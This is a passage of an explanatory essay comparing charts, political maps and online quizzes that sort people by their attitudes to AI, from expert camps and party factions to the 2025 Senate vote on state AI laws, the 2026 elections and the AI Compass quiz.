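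The consultancy McKinsey applied the four names to a survey of 3,002 US employees in October and November 2024, and the groups again seem to fall along a single line. In *From doom to zoom in AI*, 16 percent of doomers and 67 percent of zoomers report extensive familiarity with generative AI. Across all six survey statements, doomers generally agreed least and zoomers most. Gloomers and bloomers were about equally common, and doomers were a clear minority. But the statements covered matters such as comfort with AI's results and plans to use it more, and none mentioned extinction. An employee whom McKinsey calls a doomer may therefore have very little in common with Yudkowsky, who has thought about AI for decades.

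The technology policy analyst Adam Thierer has drawn his four camps (optimists, skeptics, realists and absolutists) both as a line and as a horseshoe. The horseshoe keeps the camps in the same order, but its two ends are close together across the gap as well as far apart along the curve. Nothing on the line explains why the most distant camps should be close, so the horseshoe in effect adds a second axis without labelling it.

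From the New World's *The AI Trident* sorts people by whether they see spiritual significance in AI. The most committed accelerationists and doomers are close together on this question, although they want opposite things. It places Yann LeCun on the secular side and Hinton on the other, among people who talk about AI the way religions talk about the end of the world.

### Who counts as a neighbour

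In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan introduce a new research organisation with a chart that groups together people whom most maps separate. The vertical axis shows how seriously a person takes AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis shows how seriously they take downstream bottlenecks, which are the organisational, legal and social obstacles between a capable AI system and a change in people's lives.

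The top left, high on potential and low on bottlenecks, is "technological determinism". People there expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues place many heads of AI companies in this corner, including those who predict a century's progress in a few years. They also place some of the industry's strongest critics there, because these critics see slowing the growth of AI's capabilities as the main way to keep society safe. People in the bottom right treat existing professions, processes and institutions as fixed, and want technology to fit them. Kapoor and colleagues put their own organisation in the top right, where they think few people belong.

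Kapoor and colleagues use medicine to illustrate the differences between the camps. A determinist says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. A defender of existing institutions replies that clinical trials take years, whatever AI does for drug discovery. Kapoor and colleagues accept that reply and ask whether trials could be faster, for instance by doing some of the testing in computer simulations.

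Morris's chart separates the company heads from the doomers by valence, though both are on the strong and fast side. Hoffman's line puts people who want to stop AI and people who want to accelerate it at opposite ends. The difference disappears in November 2026 because neither axis concerns whether AI's effects will be good or bad. All of these placements are correct, because Amodei and Yudkowsky both expect AI to be powerful enough to remake the world but disagree about whether anyone should build it. A reader needs an axis for risk or valence to predict who will support a halt, but the bottleneck axis is more useful for predicting who will be interested in reforming clinical trials.

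| Chart | Questions | Opposite corners |
|---|---|---|
| Schubert | How fast is AI moving towards AGI? How risky is it? | Boosters and realists; doomers and skeptics |
| Morris | Is AI good or bad? How strong is it, and how fast is it advancing? | Hype and Denial; Doom and Normalcy |
| Kapoor and colleagues | How much could AI transform society? How much do bottlenecks matter? | Determinists and defenders of existing institutions; Kapoor and colleagues and a corner they do not discuss |

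Narayanan and Kapoor appear in different camps on different maps. In June 2026, Morris put their 2025 essay under Normalcy and cited their 2024 work among the sources for Denial. By November, they had placed themselves among people who take AI's potential seriously. Their views may have changed, since they now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but the change of axes would have been enough to move them. Someone who expects powerful AI and slow social change falls somewhere in the middle of Morris's combined axis, because the two beliefs point toward opposite ends. The November chart places that pair of beliefs in its own corner.

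They would also be hard to place on Schubert's grid. They see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, where progress is rapid, and its performance on open-ended tasks. The grid has a single axis for speed, so placing them on it would mean averaging the two.

### Where the cut falls

Where a chart divides an axis affects who is grouped together. Suppose the axis is a person's stated probability of catastrophe. If the dividing line is at 1 percent, someone who says 5 percent and someone who says 50 percent are both in the worried group. A line at 20 percent separates them, and a line at 60 percent puts both in the unworried group. The line at 20 percent also separates people who say 19 and 21 percent, while grouping those who say 21 percent with those who say 99.

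Raising the cutoff from 20 to 30 percent moves Amodei, who says 25 percent, from Yudkowsky's half of the chart to LeCun's. According to Morris, Hinton has given figures of 10, 20 and 50 percent in different interviews, so with a cutoff of 30 percent, his half would depend on which interview the chart used.

A mapmaker can justify a dividing line by tying it to a decision. Suppose a pause in AI development would halve the chance of catastrophe but sacrifice 1 percent of everything at stake. The pause is worthwhile if half the chance of catastrophe is more than 1 percent, so people who put that chance at 5 percent and at 50 percent should both support it, as should anyone above 2 percent. If the pause would sacrifice 10 percent, the threshold rises to 20 percent and they should disagree. The right place to divide the axis therefore depends on the decision and what it would sacrifice. Morris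 describes valence and effectiveness as ranges and gives no threshold for either.

Dividing people into quadrants misrepresents those with moderate views the most. Morris says that Normalcy is less extreme than the other three narratives, but on a grid it occupies a whole corner, diagonally opposite Doom. The grid puts someone who is mildly hopeful about AI and considers it fairly useful in the same cell as someone who thinks it is harmless and trivial.

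### When the answers go together

Even a sensible cut leaves some cells with few people if answers to the two questions are related. Suppose 100 people split evenly on each of two yes-or-no questions. The correlation between the answers is here the share of people who give the same answer to both minus the share who give different answers. If the correlation is 0.6, 80 people give the same answer to both and 20 don't (0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6), so the four cells hold 40, 10, 10 and 40 people. With no correlation, each cell would hold 25.

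Cutting each scale in half also makes the two questions look less related than they are. Suppose people answer both questions on a continuous scale, their answers follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is 0.6. If the mapmaker then cuts each scale in the middle, the four cells hold about 35, 15, 15 and 35 percent of people, and the correlation falls to about 0.41.

The two axes can also be negatively correlated. Kapoor and colleagues describe polarisation between communities that take the technology seriously and communities that take the bottlenecks seriously, with few people doing both. If the correlation were −0.6, then out of 100 people there would be 40 determinists, 40 defenders of existing institutions, 10 people in the top right and 10 in the bottom left. A single line between the two largest groups would describe most people, and the second axis would mainly make a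 minority visible. That may be reason enough to include it, especially for people who hope the minority will grow.

Adding questions doesn't solve the grid's problems, because three yes-or-no questions need eight cells. In the discussion under *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, a reader, Lewis Smith, proposed three axes: how dangerous existential risk is, how much to worry about AI and power, and how hard the existential risk is to fix. Smith saw Yoshua Bengio as fairly concerned about both extinction and power, and Yudkowsky, who wants to shut AI development down, as extremely concerned about extinction but fairly relaxed about power. Judging by his public statements, Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with Yudkowsky on both counts and differed mainly on how hard the problem is to solve. A chart with only the danger and power axes would put Altman and Yudkowsky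 in the same cell.

Long replied that his scheme might need a two-by-two matrix, or else two kinds of booster: those who think catastrophe unlikely, and those who think the risk is high enough to need solving but expect to solve it. Another reader doubted Smith's placement of Yudkowsky, who might seem calm about power only because he fears something else more. Smith conceded that Yudkowsky may have been a bad example. Any axis that measures worry is ambiguous in this way, because it can show either how much something troubles a person or how it ranks among their troubles.

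Some of the eight cells also don't describe a possible person, because someone who sees no existential danger has no view on how hard it is to remove. The four cells for people who see no such danger therefore reduce to two, leaving six. Smith expected boosters to deny that "the alignment problem" is even coherent.

### The blank cell

The top-left cell of Schubert's grid, for slow progress and little risk, had no obvious occupants. Long asked whether anyone in the public conversation held both views, and guessed that such people think AI is not a big deal and that society has other problems. Schubert agreed, and added that people who find AI less important take less part in debates about it, which makes them less visible. He named one exception, the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks AI will eventually be enormously important but expects smaller near-term effects than boosters and doomers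 do.

Correlation alone does not explain why the skeptics' cell is empty. If people split evenly on both questions, diagonally opposite cells hold equal numbers, so a correlation that emptied the skeptics' cell would also empty the doomers' cell. But there are people in the doomers' cell, so either the splits are uneven or something keeps the skeptics from being seen.

Schubert's explanation would be enough, and it could also make speed and danger look almost unrelated. Of the 100 people in the earlier example, 40 expect fast progress and serious risk, 40 expect slow progress and little risk, and 10 are in each of the other cells. If only one in 20 of those who expect slow progress and little risk join the debate, but half the people in every other cell do, the debate has 20 doomers, 5 boosters, 5 realists and 2 skeptics. Among these 32 people, the correlation between the two answers is about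 0.09, compared with 0.6 among all 100. A mapmaker who listened only to the 32 would conclude that speed and danger are almost separate questions, which is ideal for a quadrant chart, even though the two are closely linked in the whole population. Statisticians call this effect Berkson's paradox.

Some people in the cell may speak without anyone repeating what they say. Morris notes that news and social media amplify extreme and negative narratives, and suggests that Normalcy gets less attention because it is neither. Others may be in the wrong cell. The newsletter Slow Boring argues that most people outside the doom camp are not optimists deep down but doubters of AI's power, some of whom think AI is a bubble about to burst. If so, a map that divides people only by their fear of extinction will count many of these doubters as boosters. (Not all of them belong in the top left, since a person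 who expects a crash may consider that a serious risk.)

Economists fill much of the equivalent cell on Morris's chart. Normalcy there includes forecasts that AI will replace workers slowly, or that new kinds of work will make up for the jobs it removes, and the old observation that computers showed up everywhere except in the productivity statistics. People who hold these views publish a great deal, but about wages and growth, so a mapmaker who collects examples from debates about extinction will seldom come across them.

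The "slow progress" half of the cell has also become harder to defend. Morris argues that Normalcy underestimates the pace, citing AI's solutions to long-standing mathematical problems and Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model after it found many critical security flaws. Kapoor and colleagues now base their case for gradual change on human and organisational limits, and expect the technology to keep advancing quickly. They have moved to the fast side if the horizontal axis measures AI's capabilities, but remain on the slow side if it measures the speed of social change. Hanson would also change sides if the axis measured how important AI will eventually be, regardless of when.

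## Where does party politics fit on the maps?

Most of the explainers of 2023 ignored left and right because they were describing quarrels inside an industry. The Post's guide, as carried by ITPro Today, placed its factions in Silicon Valley's "insular" AI sector, and Semafor listed groups within the tech industry. The people on these maps ran laboratories, wrote papers or paid for research. Few held office, and Congress had not yet held a vote on AI that showed where the parties stood. Some camps also mixed people with opposing politics. *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, for example, grouped Timnit Gebru, who criticises large companies from the left, with Klon Kitchen, a conservative national security analyst, as realists.

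Party politics entered the debate as governments began to act. By the time Axios published *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024), "AI safety" resembled "election integrity", a phrase that everyone supports and each side defines for itself. UnHerd (2025) described rival factions within the Trump administration and saw their influence in a speech by Vice President JD Vance that promised to deregulate AI, cripple America's adversaries and put American workers at the centre. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), NPR's guide to the factions, is illustrated with a picture of Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former adviser, and David Sacks, his AI adviser, alongside Gebru, Dario Amodei and Geoffrey Hinton.

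### Justen's tribes

Justen's guide adds two Republican camps to the older ones. To count as a tribe, a group needs camaraderie and shared institutions as well as common beliefs.

Justen begins with the Extropians, a 1990s mailing list whose members hoped technology would free people from biological and political limits. Eliezer Yudkowsky joined as a teenager. Around 1998 he declared that "reaching the Singularity as fast as possible" was his provisional meaning of life. (The Singularity is the point at which machine intelligence rapidly surpasses human intelligence.) In 2010 he introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, who gave them their first major investment within weeks. The best-known doomer was therefore once effectively an accelerationist. He changed his mind about whether powerful AI would be safe, but still believed it was coming.

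The AI safety tribe grew out of two networks, one around Yudkowsky and LessWrong and one around Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The foundation has directed more than $530 million to work on AI risk since 2016, and it also funds Justen's employer. The two networks disagree most bitterly about Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders on safety. Many people close to Yudkowsky consider Anthropic hypocritical for building what it warns about, while many close to Open Philanthropy hope that a cautious company at the frontier can do the necessary research, shame its rivals into better commitments and warn governments in time. Dustin Moskovitz, the foundation's main funder, was also a major early investor in Anthropic.

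Justen calls what became of the ethics camp "Bluesky AI", after the social network. It has merged into a broader left-leaning coalition that largely opposes AI in its present form. Its members still object to bias and the exploitation of data workers, and now also raise water use, energy, copyright and the decline of critical thinking. Justen thinks they despise AI products more than the people who fear extinction do, since the typical safety advocate likes technology and "loves a good Waymo ride". Both groups would be near the bad end of Morris's good-to-bad valence axis, which would not show this difference in temperament.

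On the right, the Tech Right inherited e/acc's outlook as Silicon Valley moved towards Trump. Justen's examples are Marc Andreessen and Sacks, who want to accelerate AI, oppose regulation and put America first. The MAGA base, represented by Bannon and the Georgia Republican Marjorie Taylor Greene, distrusts the companies that the Tech Right wants to free from regulation. It worries about jobs, children, and traditional family and religious values. The two tribes compete for influence in the White House, where neither AI safety nor Bluesky AI has any power.

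Justen leaves out three groups that other mapmakers might include. The "normal technology" thinkers have an influential essay but no movement behind it. Academic researchers have no shared, passionate ideology about AI's future. Justen omits China hawks, who are close to the "warriors" of the 2023 essay that Schneier on Security reprints, because nearly everyone in Washington wants to beat China and people use that aim to defend contradictory policies. Safety advocates say the US will beat China by denying it advanced chips, while the Tech Right says the US will beat China by selling chips widely so that other countries come to depend on American technology.

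The MAGA base may not pass Justen's tests any better than the China hawks do. Its members had camaraderie and media long before they had opinions about AI. But institutions specific to AI have started to appear. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) describes Humans First, an organisation that says it represents the MAGA base and conservatives on AI. People familiar with the administration told Axios that nobody in the group had any influence in the White House.

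### The vote on state AI laws

The two Republican tribes clashed in 2025 over a provision in Trump's tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), the provision was the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, and Sacks and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supported it. Bannon, Greene and the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul opposed it, as did Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren on the left. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, as Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025) reported.

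A line from doomers to accelerationists explains who lost much better than who won. The Tech Right, which lost, sits at one end of it. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who co-sponsored the amendment, defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. But in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, she also looked forward to a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership" in AI, so she would have to be placed near the Tech Right on this line even though she had just helped defeat it.

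The centre also voted to remove the ban, although Justen calls the winners a "horseshoe coalition", which suggests that the far left and far right joined forces against the centre. Susan Collins, a moderate Republican, was another sponsor of the amendment, and Inside Privacy, a legal blog, lists 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the ban's opponents. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just decided to retire, was the only senator who voted to keep the ban. Even Ted Cruz, who had negotiated for the ban, voted to remove it.

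A 99 to 1 vote is very weak evidence of who belongs together, because it puts almost everybody on the same side. Political scientists who estimate ideology from voting records usually throw out such lopsided votes for this reason. The margin also exaggerates how firmly senators opposed the plan. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who led the amendment, had earlier agreed with Cruz on a five-year version that exempted some state laws. She turned against the ban again when that deal collapsed during an all-night session.

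The later fights are better evidence of an alliance because its members kept taking part. When the Tech Right tried to put similar language into a defence bill that November, more than 290 state lawmakers signed letters against it, and the attempt failed. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatening to withhold federal broadband money. Sacks stood beside him, while Bannon accused "tech bros" of driving away Trump's own base. Sanders and Schneier (2026) write in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that the order clarified where the factions in both parties stood, although few leaders had yet taken a strong position.

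Bannon's views show how poorly the older labels fit. According to Founding Fuel's *Who Will Win the MAGA Crown?*, he signed an international appeal to pause the development of superintelligence, so his policy could place him among the doomers. But his wing of the movement fears that AI will concentrate power in unelected companies and weaken national sovereignty. The populists in The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* have similar worries about displaced workers, a small unaccountable elite, and harm to families and children. The ethicists also worry about concentrated power and labour. A map that sorted people only by the harms they name might put Bannon closer to Gebru than to Yudkowsky.

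### Redrawing the political axis

In *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, political scientist Kyle Saunders keeps the parties and adds AI as a second division. Saunders starts from a chart with economics on the horizontal axis, from redistribution to free markets, and social views on the vertical axis, with liberals at the top. In 1960, the line that best separated Democrats from Republicans was nearly vertical because the parties divided over economics. By 2024, it had turned clockwise by about ninety degrees and was almost flat, with "cosmopolitans" above it and "populists" below, and education best predicted a person's side. Saunders says the angles are a visual aid and nobody has measured them.

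In 2026 he draws a new vertical line for AI, with opponents on the left and supporters on the right. It cuts through both parties and produces four groups:

| | Against AI | For AI |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Elizabeth Warren, Bernie Sanders, Lina Khan, labour unions | Reid Hoffman, Gavin Newsom, Alex Bores |
| Republicans | Josh Hawley, Steve Bannon, Marsha Blackburn | Marc Andreessen, David Sacks, JD Vance, Elon Musk |

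The chart puts Hawley and Sanders on the same side, as they were in the fight over state laws. Saunders is careful not to overstate how much they share. Khan, who ran the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, and Hawley both attack the power of big technology companies. But Khan tried to block mergers, while Hawley wants to ban TikTok and change the law that shields platforms from liability for their users' posts.

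Saunders calls the AI line new, but it runs almost exactly where the party line ran in 1960. If he has drawn it correctly, people's opinions about AI follow their opinions about markets and redistribution, and AI has revived an old division. Sanders and Andreessen fit this pattern well enough, but Rand Paul does not, because he opposed the ban on state laws despite being about as devoted to free markets as any senator.

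The right angle between the lines is also misleading, because it implies that party and views on AI are unrelated. Saunders says that supporters of AI are a minority among Democratic policymakers but run the executive branch on the Republican side. If so, party would be a fair guide to a policymaker's view, even though all four cells have people in them. Saunders limits the map to politicians, donors and advisers because ordinary voters ranked AI well below inflation and health care when he wrote in May 2026.

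Once the parties are added, neither line on the chart concerns extinction, the question that began the debate. Anthropic, for example, doesn't fit anywhere on it. Democrats who oppose AI distrust companies like Anthropic, Democrats who support AI are out of power, and the accelerationists reject the company's emphasis on safety. Hawley would regulate it along with Meta and Google. Saunders thinks this partly explains why Anthropic appeared at the Vatican beside Pope Leo XIV for his first encyclical, though he accepts that publicity and a shared interest in understanding how AI models work may be enough to explain it.

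In *A New Political Compass*, Stanford political scientist Dan Zimmer replaces left and right with a technological "Up" and an ecological "Down". Up-wingers think of life as information processing, which could move from flesh to machines and spread through the universe. Down-wingers think of life as a web of systems that people must keep in balance on Earth. Zimmer traces both views to cybernetics, a science of the 1940s that studied animals and machines as self-regulating systems. He takes the terms from a 1973 manifesto by the futurist FM-2030, who used "Down" for everyone who did not share his hopes.

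Zimmer's scale has seven steps. At the top he puts effective accelerationism, which would pursue technological transcendence however many people it harmed. One step down are mainstream transhumanism and the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter that accelerationists mocked. Green parties that want to give up economic growth are near the bottom, just above the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement. Justen's history of the Extropians helps explain why the Future of Life Institute is so close to the accelerationists, since both camps inherited the same picture of the future and disagree about how to survive getting there.

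The scale would not have helped anyone predict votes in 2025, because Zimmer applies it only to people who have transferred their loyalty from humanity to life as a whole. A senator who objects to deepfakes has not done that, and neither has Bannon, whom Zimmer quotes as complaining that the technology magnates care nothing for "the human being". Zimmer thinks Bannon is broadly right. Bannon, Sanders and Cantwell all belong to the older politics of human welfare, so the scale leaves out most of the coalition that defeated the Tech Right.

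### Has the left engaged with AI?

Maps that include politics usually show the left as a camp of critics. In early 2026 the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans argued in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* that these critics had refused to think about advanced AI at all. He quotes *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1*, which all describe chatbots as machines that rearrange text without understanding it. He traces the idea to Emily Bender, who holds that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, in principle, learn meaning. No improvement in the systems could refute that claim. Kagan-Kans thinks many readers have mistaken a philosophical definition for a measurement of what AI can do.

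Kagan-Kans thinks the idea lasted because researchers who expected rapid progress left universities for companies, which had the computing power. People who trust academics and distrust companies therefore hear mainly from doubters. Justen's figures fit this account. In the United States, 71 percent of new AI PhDs go into industry and 20 percent into academia; the split was once about even. The doubters' forecasts have done badly. In autumn 2025 *n+1* predicted that AI's improvement would stall, a few weeks before three much stronger models came out. Kagan-Kans worries that people who expect a bubble to burst will not prepare for mass unemployment or negotiate treaties to slow a race.

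His evidence comes mostly from magazines and social media, and he treats Bernie Sanders and other politicians who take AI seriously as exceptions. Brian Merchant, who writes about technology and labour, looked at a different part of the left in his reply, *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. Screenwriters and actors went on strike in 2023, with public support, partly to stop executives from using AI against them. Unions backed a California bill to limit automated management, artists protested against companies that trained models on their work without consent, and environmental groups explained how much energy and water data centres use. Polls show that Americans are more worried than enthusiastic about AI, and Merchant gives left-liberal critics much of the credit. He also gives some to AI executives, who keep announcing that they will automate everyone's job.

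Kagan-Kans and Merchant can both be right, because one asks what the left believes about AI's abilities and the other asks what it has won. A union can bargain over automation without settling whether a chatbot understands anything. The disagreement matters more for plans that depend on how capable AI becomes. Germany's Left party, for instance, campaigned for a fair share of the benefits of automation, but in *Why left-wing parties are not pushing for GenAI*, AlgorithmWatch found the promise at the very bottom of a 60-page manifesto. An elected official from the party said that discrimination and surveillance were more tangible. In *The left need sharper AI politics*, a New York Times columnist likewise finds many gestures towards an alternative future but not much of an agenda. Bracy writes as a progressive in *The Critics are Right* and mostly sides with the critics. Aftermath rejects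 the framing because workers of every political leaning dislike AI that their employers force on them.

Kate Gage, who runs the Higher Ground Institute, has since given much of Merchant's left its own camp, the AI Populists. It is one of six in *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), alongside the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. The AI Populists think the problem is who controls AI, and do not object to the technology itself. In the guide's September edition, Gage says every other faction is defined by its answer to "what is AI?" On her account, Kagan-Kans is faulting the AI Populists for not answering a question that doesn't define them.

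### The elections of November 2026

Three of Gage's factions spent heavily on the congressional elections, mostly through super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. By 6 November, the Tech Right's super PACs had spent $27.9 million, and those of AI Safety and the AI Populists had spent a combined $44.4 million. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, also counts the cryptocurrency industry's spending and finds that the side the crypto and AI industries backed lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called.

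The Tech Right's main network, with money from Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose three competitive races and lost all three. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that a rival network, Public First, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Public First is also largely an AI company's project, since Anthropic gave $40 million to its nonprofit arm. A map with one camp for "the industry" would put both networks in it.

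Public First deliberately backed candidates from both parties, so its results are a useful test of whether AI now cuts across party lines. Gage names nine of its candidates. All four Democrats won, and four of the five Republicans lost. Guessing a win for every Democrat and a loss for every Republican would have been right for eight of the nine. All ten candidates the AI Populists opposed in the general election lost, but nine of them were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping the Democrats, so AI may have contributed to the wave too.

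The donors crossed party lines more readily than the voters did. In Florida's 25th district, the Tech Right's network supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won, and Public First supported his Republican opponent. This fits Saunders's chart, but an earlier contest in New York fits it less well. Saunders lists Alex Bores as a Democrat who supports AI, but Bores also wrote a state law to regulate it. In his congressional primary, the Tech Right spent $8.2 million against him and pro-safety groups spent $21.3 million for him, and he lost by 39 percent to 35. Being "for AI" can mean liking the technology or wanting to leave the companies that make it unregulated, and the donors cared about the second.

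Local votes on data centres had no party labels on the ballot, and the industry lost 40 of 41. Pearls and Irritations' *The Tech Right and MAGA are heading for a collision* describes strongly pro-Trump communities in Ohio, Virginia, Georgia and Arizona fighting power lines and substations as electricity bills rose. According to Gage, three-quarters of Democrats and nearly two-thirds of Republicans oppose a data centre near them, a much smaller gap than on most national issues. Unions are less united, because the building trades want the construction jobs.

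These votes come closest to showing AI Populists and MAGA Populists acting as one bloc, but they were about data centres rather than AI itself. In *Speaking to capital*, jodi7768 reports that most of the opposition Gallup found came from concern about the environment, energy and other resources. A person can vote against a data centre for those reasons and still use a chatbot every day.

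## How do the quizzes that place a reader on a chart work?

A quiz combines many of a reader's opinions into one point on a chart, so readers can place themselves instead of looking for the public figure they most resemble. The AI quizzes imitate the Political Compass, a website from 2000 where visitors choose one of four levels of agreement with each of 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". According to *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow* (2024), a weighted sum of the answers places each visitor on two axes, from economic left to right and from libertarian to authoritarian.

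### From answers to coordinates

The Political Compass keeps its scoring weights private, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) worked them out in *Navigating the digital spectrum*. They submitted 372 random sets of answers to the website, recorded the resulting coordinates and fitted a linear formula to most of them. On the 50 sets they had held back, the formula was typically off by about 0.003 points on a scale from −10 to +10.

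In the reconstruction, 18 propositions affect only the economic score and 43 affect only the social score. One, about stopping multinational companies from creating monopolies, affects neither. Changing an economic answer from one extreme to the other moves the score by 1.11 points on average, compared with 0.47 for a social answer. These weights make up for the uneven number of questions, since 18 × 1.11 and 43 × 0.47 both come to about 20, the full length of an axis.

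### The AI Compass

The AI Compass, by the pseudonymous developer bambamramfan, appeared in June 2026. Simon Willison (2026), in *The AI Compass*, describes it as a quiz of 29 questions about AI and AI ethics. It places readers on a chart whose horizontal axis runs from "overhyped" to "transformative" and whose vertical axis runs from "bad" to "good". It also matches them to one of 30 archetypes, each with a short description and a "patron saint", a public figure meant to exemplify it.

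A later version has only 15 questions. Imperfect's blog post *graham-pilled toward ai* reports the blogger's scores as +4.3 for impact, the horizontal axis, and +4.9 for valence, the vertical axis. These scores made the blogger a Venture Capitalist, whose patron saint is Paul Graham, co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator. The blogger seemed to be slightly further towards "good" and "transformative" than Graham.

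This suggests that each archetype has its own point on the chart. The simplest rule would give readers the archetype whose point is nearest, although regions drawn by hand would produce similar results. Suppose the Enthusiast is at +4 for impact and +3 for valence, and the Worrier is at +1 and −1. A reader who scores +2 and +1 is √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points, from the Enthusiast and √(1² + 2²), or 2.2 points, from the Worrier. The reader is therefore a Worrier, despite being in the "good" half of the chart. If changing one answer raises the reader's valence to +2, the distances become 2.2 and 3.2, and the reader becomes an Enthusiast.

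With 30 archetypes, reversing one answer should often move a reader from one archetype to another. On a chart 20 points wide and 20 high, 30 equal square regions would each be less than 4 points across. If a 15-question quiz gave each axis seven or eight questions of equal weight, reversing a single answer would move the reader about 2.7 points. Boing Boing's *The AI compass tells you what flavor Basilisk food you are* describes its writer landing right on the border between the Skeptic and the Shrug.

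The archetypes also include details that a pair of coordinates can't support. Clearer Thinking distinguishes personality tests that sort people into types from those that measure traits by degree, such as the political compass quiz. The AI Compass measures by degree and then assigns a type. Boing Boing compared it to the Myers-Briggs personality test. According to the descriptions, a Garage Tinkerer runs AI models at home and ignores the debate, while a Venture Capitalist has written essays about this historic moment and owns stakes in start-ups. A schoolteacher could score +4.3 and +4.9 without having done any of this. The blogger who got that result was pleased to have Graham as a patron saint, but thought the description sacrificed some nuance for hype.

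### Where the camps land

The AI Compass has axes close to those of Morris's chart, so the camps land in much the same places: accelerationists in the top right, doomers in the bottom right, and ethicists who doubt AI's abilities, such as Emily Bender, in the bottom left. Other skeptics are on the left too, higher or lower depending on how much harm they see. Boing Boing's borderline result was close to the finance columnist Matt Levine, the novelist and activist Cory Doctorow, and Ed Zitron, a writer known for attacking the AI industry's finances.

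The bottom right corner holds everyone who expects large, bad effects, whether they fear extinction, mass unemployment or a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow. An ethicist who thinks facial recognition works too well could end up beside Eliezer Yudkowsky, though the two would ask for very different laws.

Doomers can also end up higher on the chart, because the vertical axis combines good and bad outcomes into one average. If a very bad future scores −10 and the alternative scores +10, Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance of the bad one gives him an average of 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10, or +5. That is almost the same as the blogger's +4.9, and an investor who expects steady, moderate benefits and no catastrophe could also score +5.

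The horizontal axis has a different problem. It treats "overhyped" and "transformative" as opposites, but a technology can be both. Railways transformed Britain in the nineteenth century and still ruined many investors who had believed the hype. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are also hard to place on other charts, might average out near the middle of this one.

Neither axis shows what a person wants done about AI. The blogger Doug Belshaw got the True Believer archetype, and he doubted that his answers justified it. The archetype's patron saint is Amanda Askell, a philosopher who has worked on the character of Anthropic's models. Belshaw's *I wouldn't call myself a 'true believer'* describes AI as more useful and consequential than blockchain and says it lets most people do things they couldn't do before, which would explain a favourable score. But he also wants better regulation,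 objects to data centres that strain local communities, and worries about surveillance as the far right rises. Most maps would count those as an ethicist's concerns. A second blogger got the same label and wasn't sure about it either (Disassociated, *Use the AI compass to chart your AI archetype*, 2026).

### Two other compasses

Before he took the AI Compass, Willison suggested in an online discussion that there might be room for a political compass of attitudes to AI. Imperfect's *ai compass tests* describes a search for existing compasses that found two.

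| Quiz | Questions | One axis | The other axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Compass | 29, later 15 | Overhyped to transformative | Bad to good |
| AI Future Compass | 20 | Existentially beneficial to existentially dangerous | Whether human institutions will handle AI safely |
| AI Safety Compass | 40 | Skeptical of AI risks to prioritising safety research | Closed source to open source |

The AI Future Compass can distinguish someone who thinks AI is dangerous in anyone's hands from someone who mainly distrusts the institutions in charge of it, while the AI Compass puts the two together. It works less well for ethicists and skeptics. Both ends of its danger axis are based on the assumption that AI will decide humanity's future, so it places someone who expects neither salvation nor extinction in the middle, with people who haven't made up their minds.

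*AI Safety Compass* is more about what people should do. Its access axis covers whether anyone should be able to download powerful models, a disagreement the other two charts leave out. Yann LeCun, for example, has long argued for open models, while Anthropic keeps its own closed. The alignment axis is harder to interpret because one end, skepticism about AI risks, is a belief about danger, while the other, prioritising safety research, is a choice of remedy. Neither end fits Yudkowsky, who is certain of the danger but has little faith in the remedy.

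The AI Safety Compass also places AI models on its chart. These placements need care because a model's answers depend heavily on how the questions are asked. Debevc and colleagues gave the Political Compass to eight language models in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other details for each version of a model. The wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly affected where a model landed.

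### Predictions and moral judgements

On the forum Hacker News, one reader complained mainly that the AI Compass mixes predictions with ethics. Someone could expect AI to end humanity, the reader wrote, and think that a good thing. The top step of Dan Zimmer's scale comes close to this view. The reader also wanted options for resignation and indifference, since most questions offered only a range from good to bad.

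Another reader had trouble with a question that asked both whether AIs are conscious and whether people have responsibilities towards them. They wanted to say that an AI might be conscious without that changing how people should treat it, but found no such option. The first half is about what AI is like and the second is about ethics, so a quiz writer who offers a single list of answers has to guess which beliefs go together.

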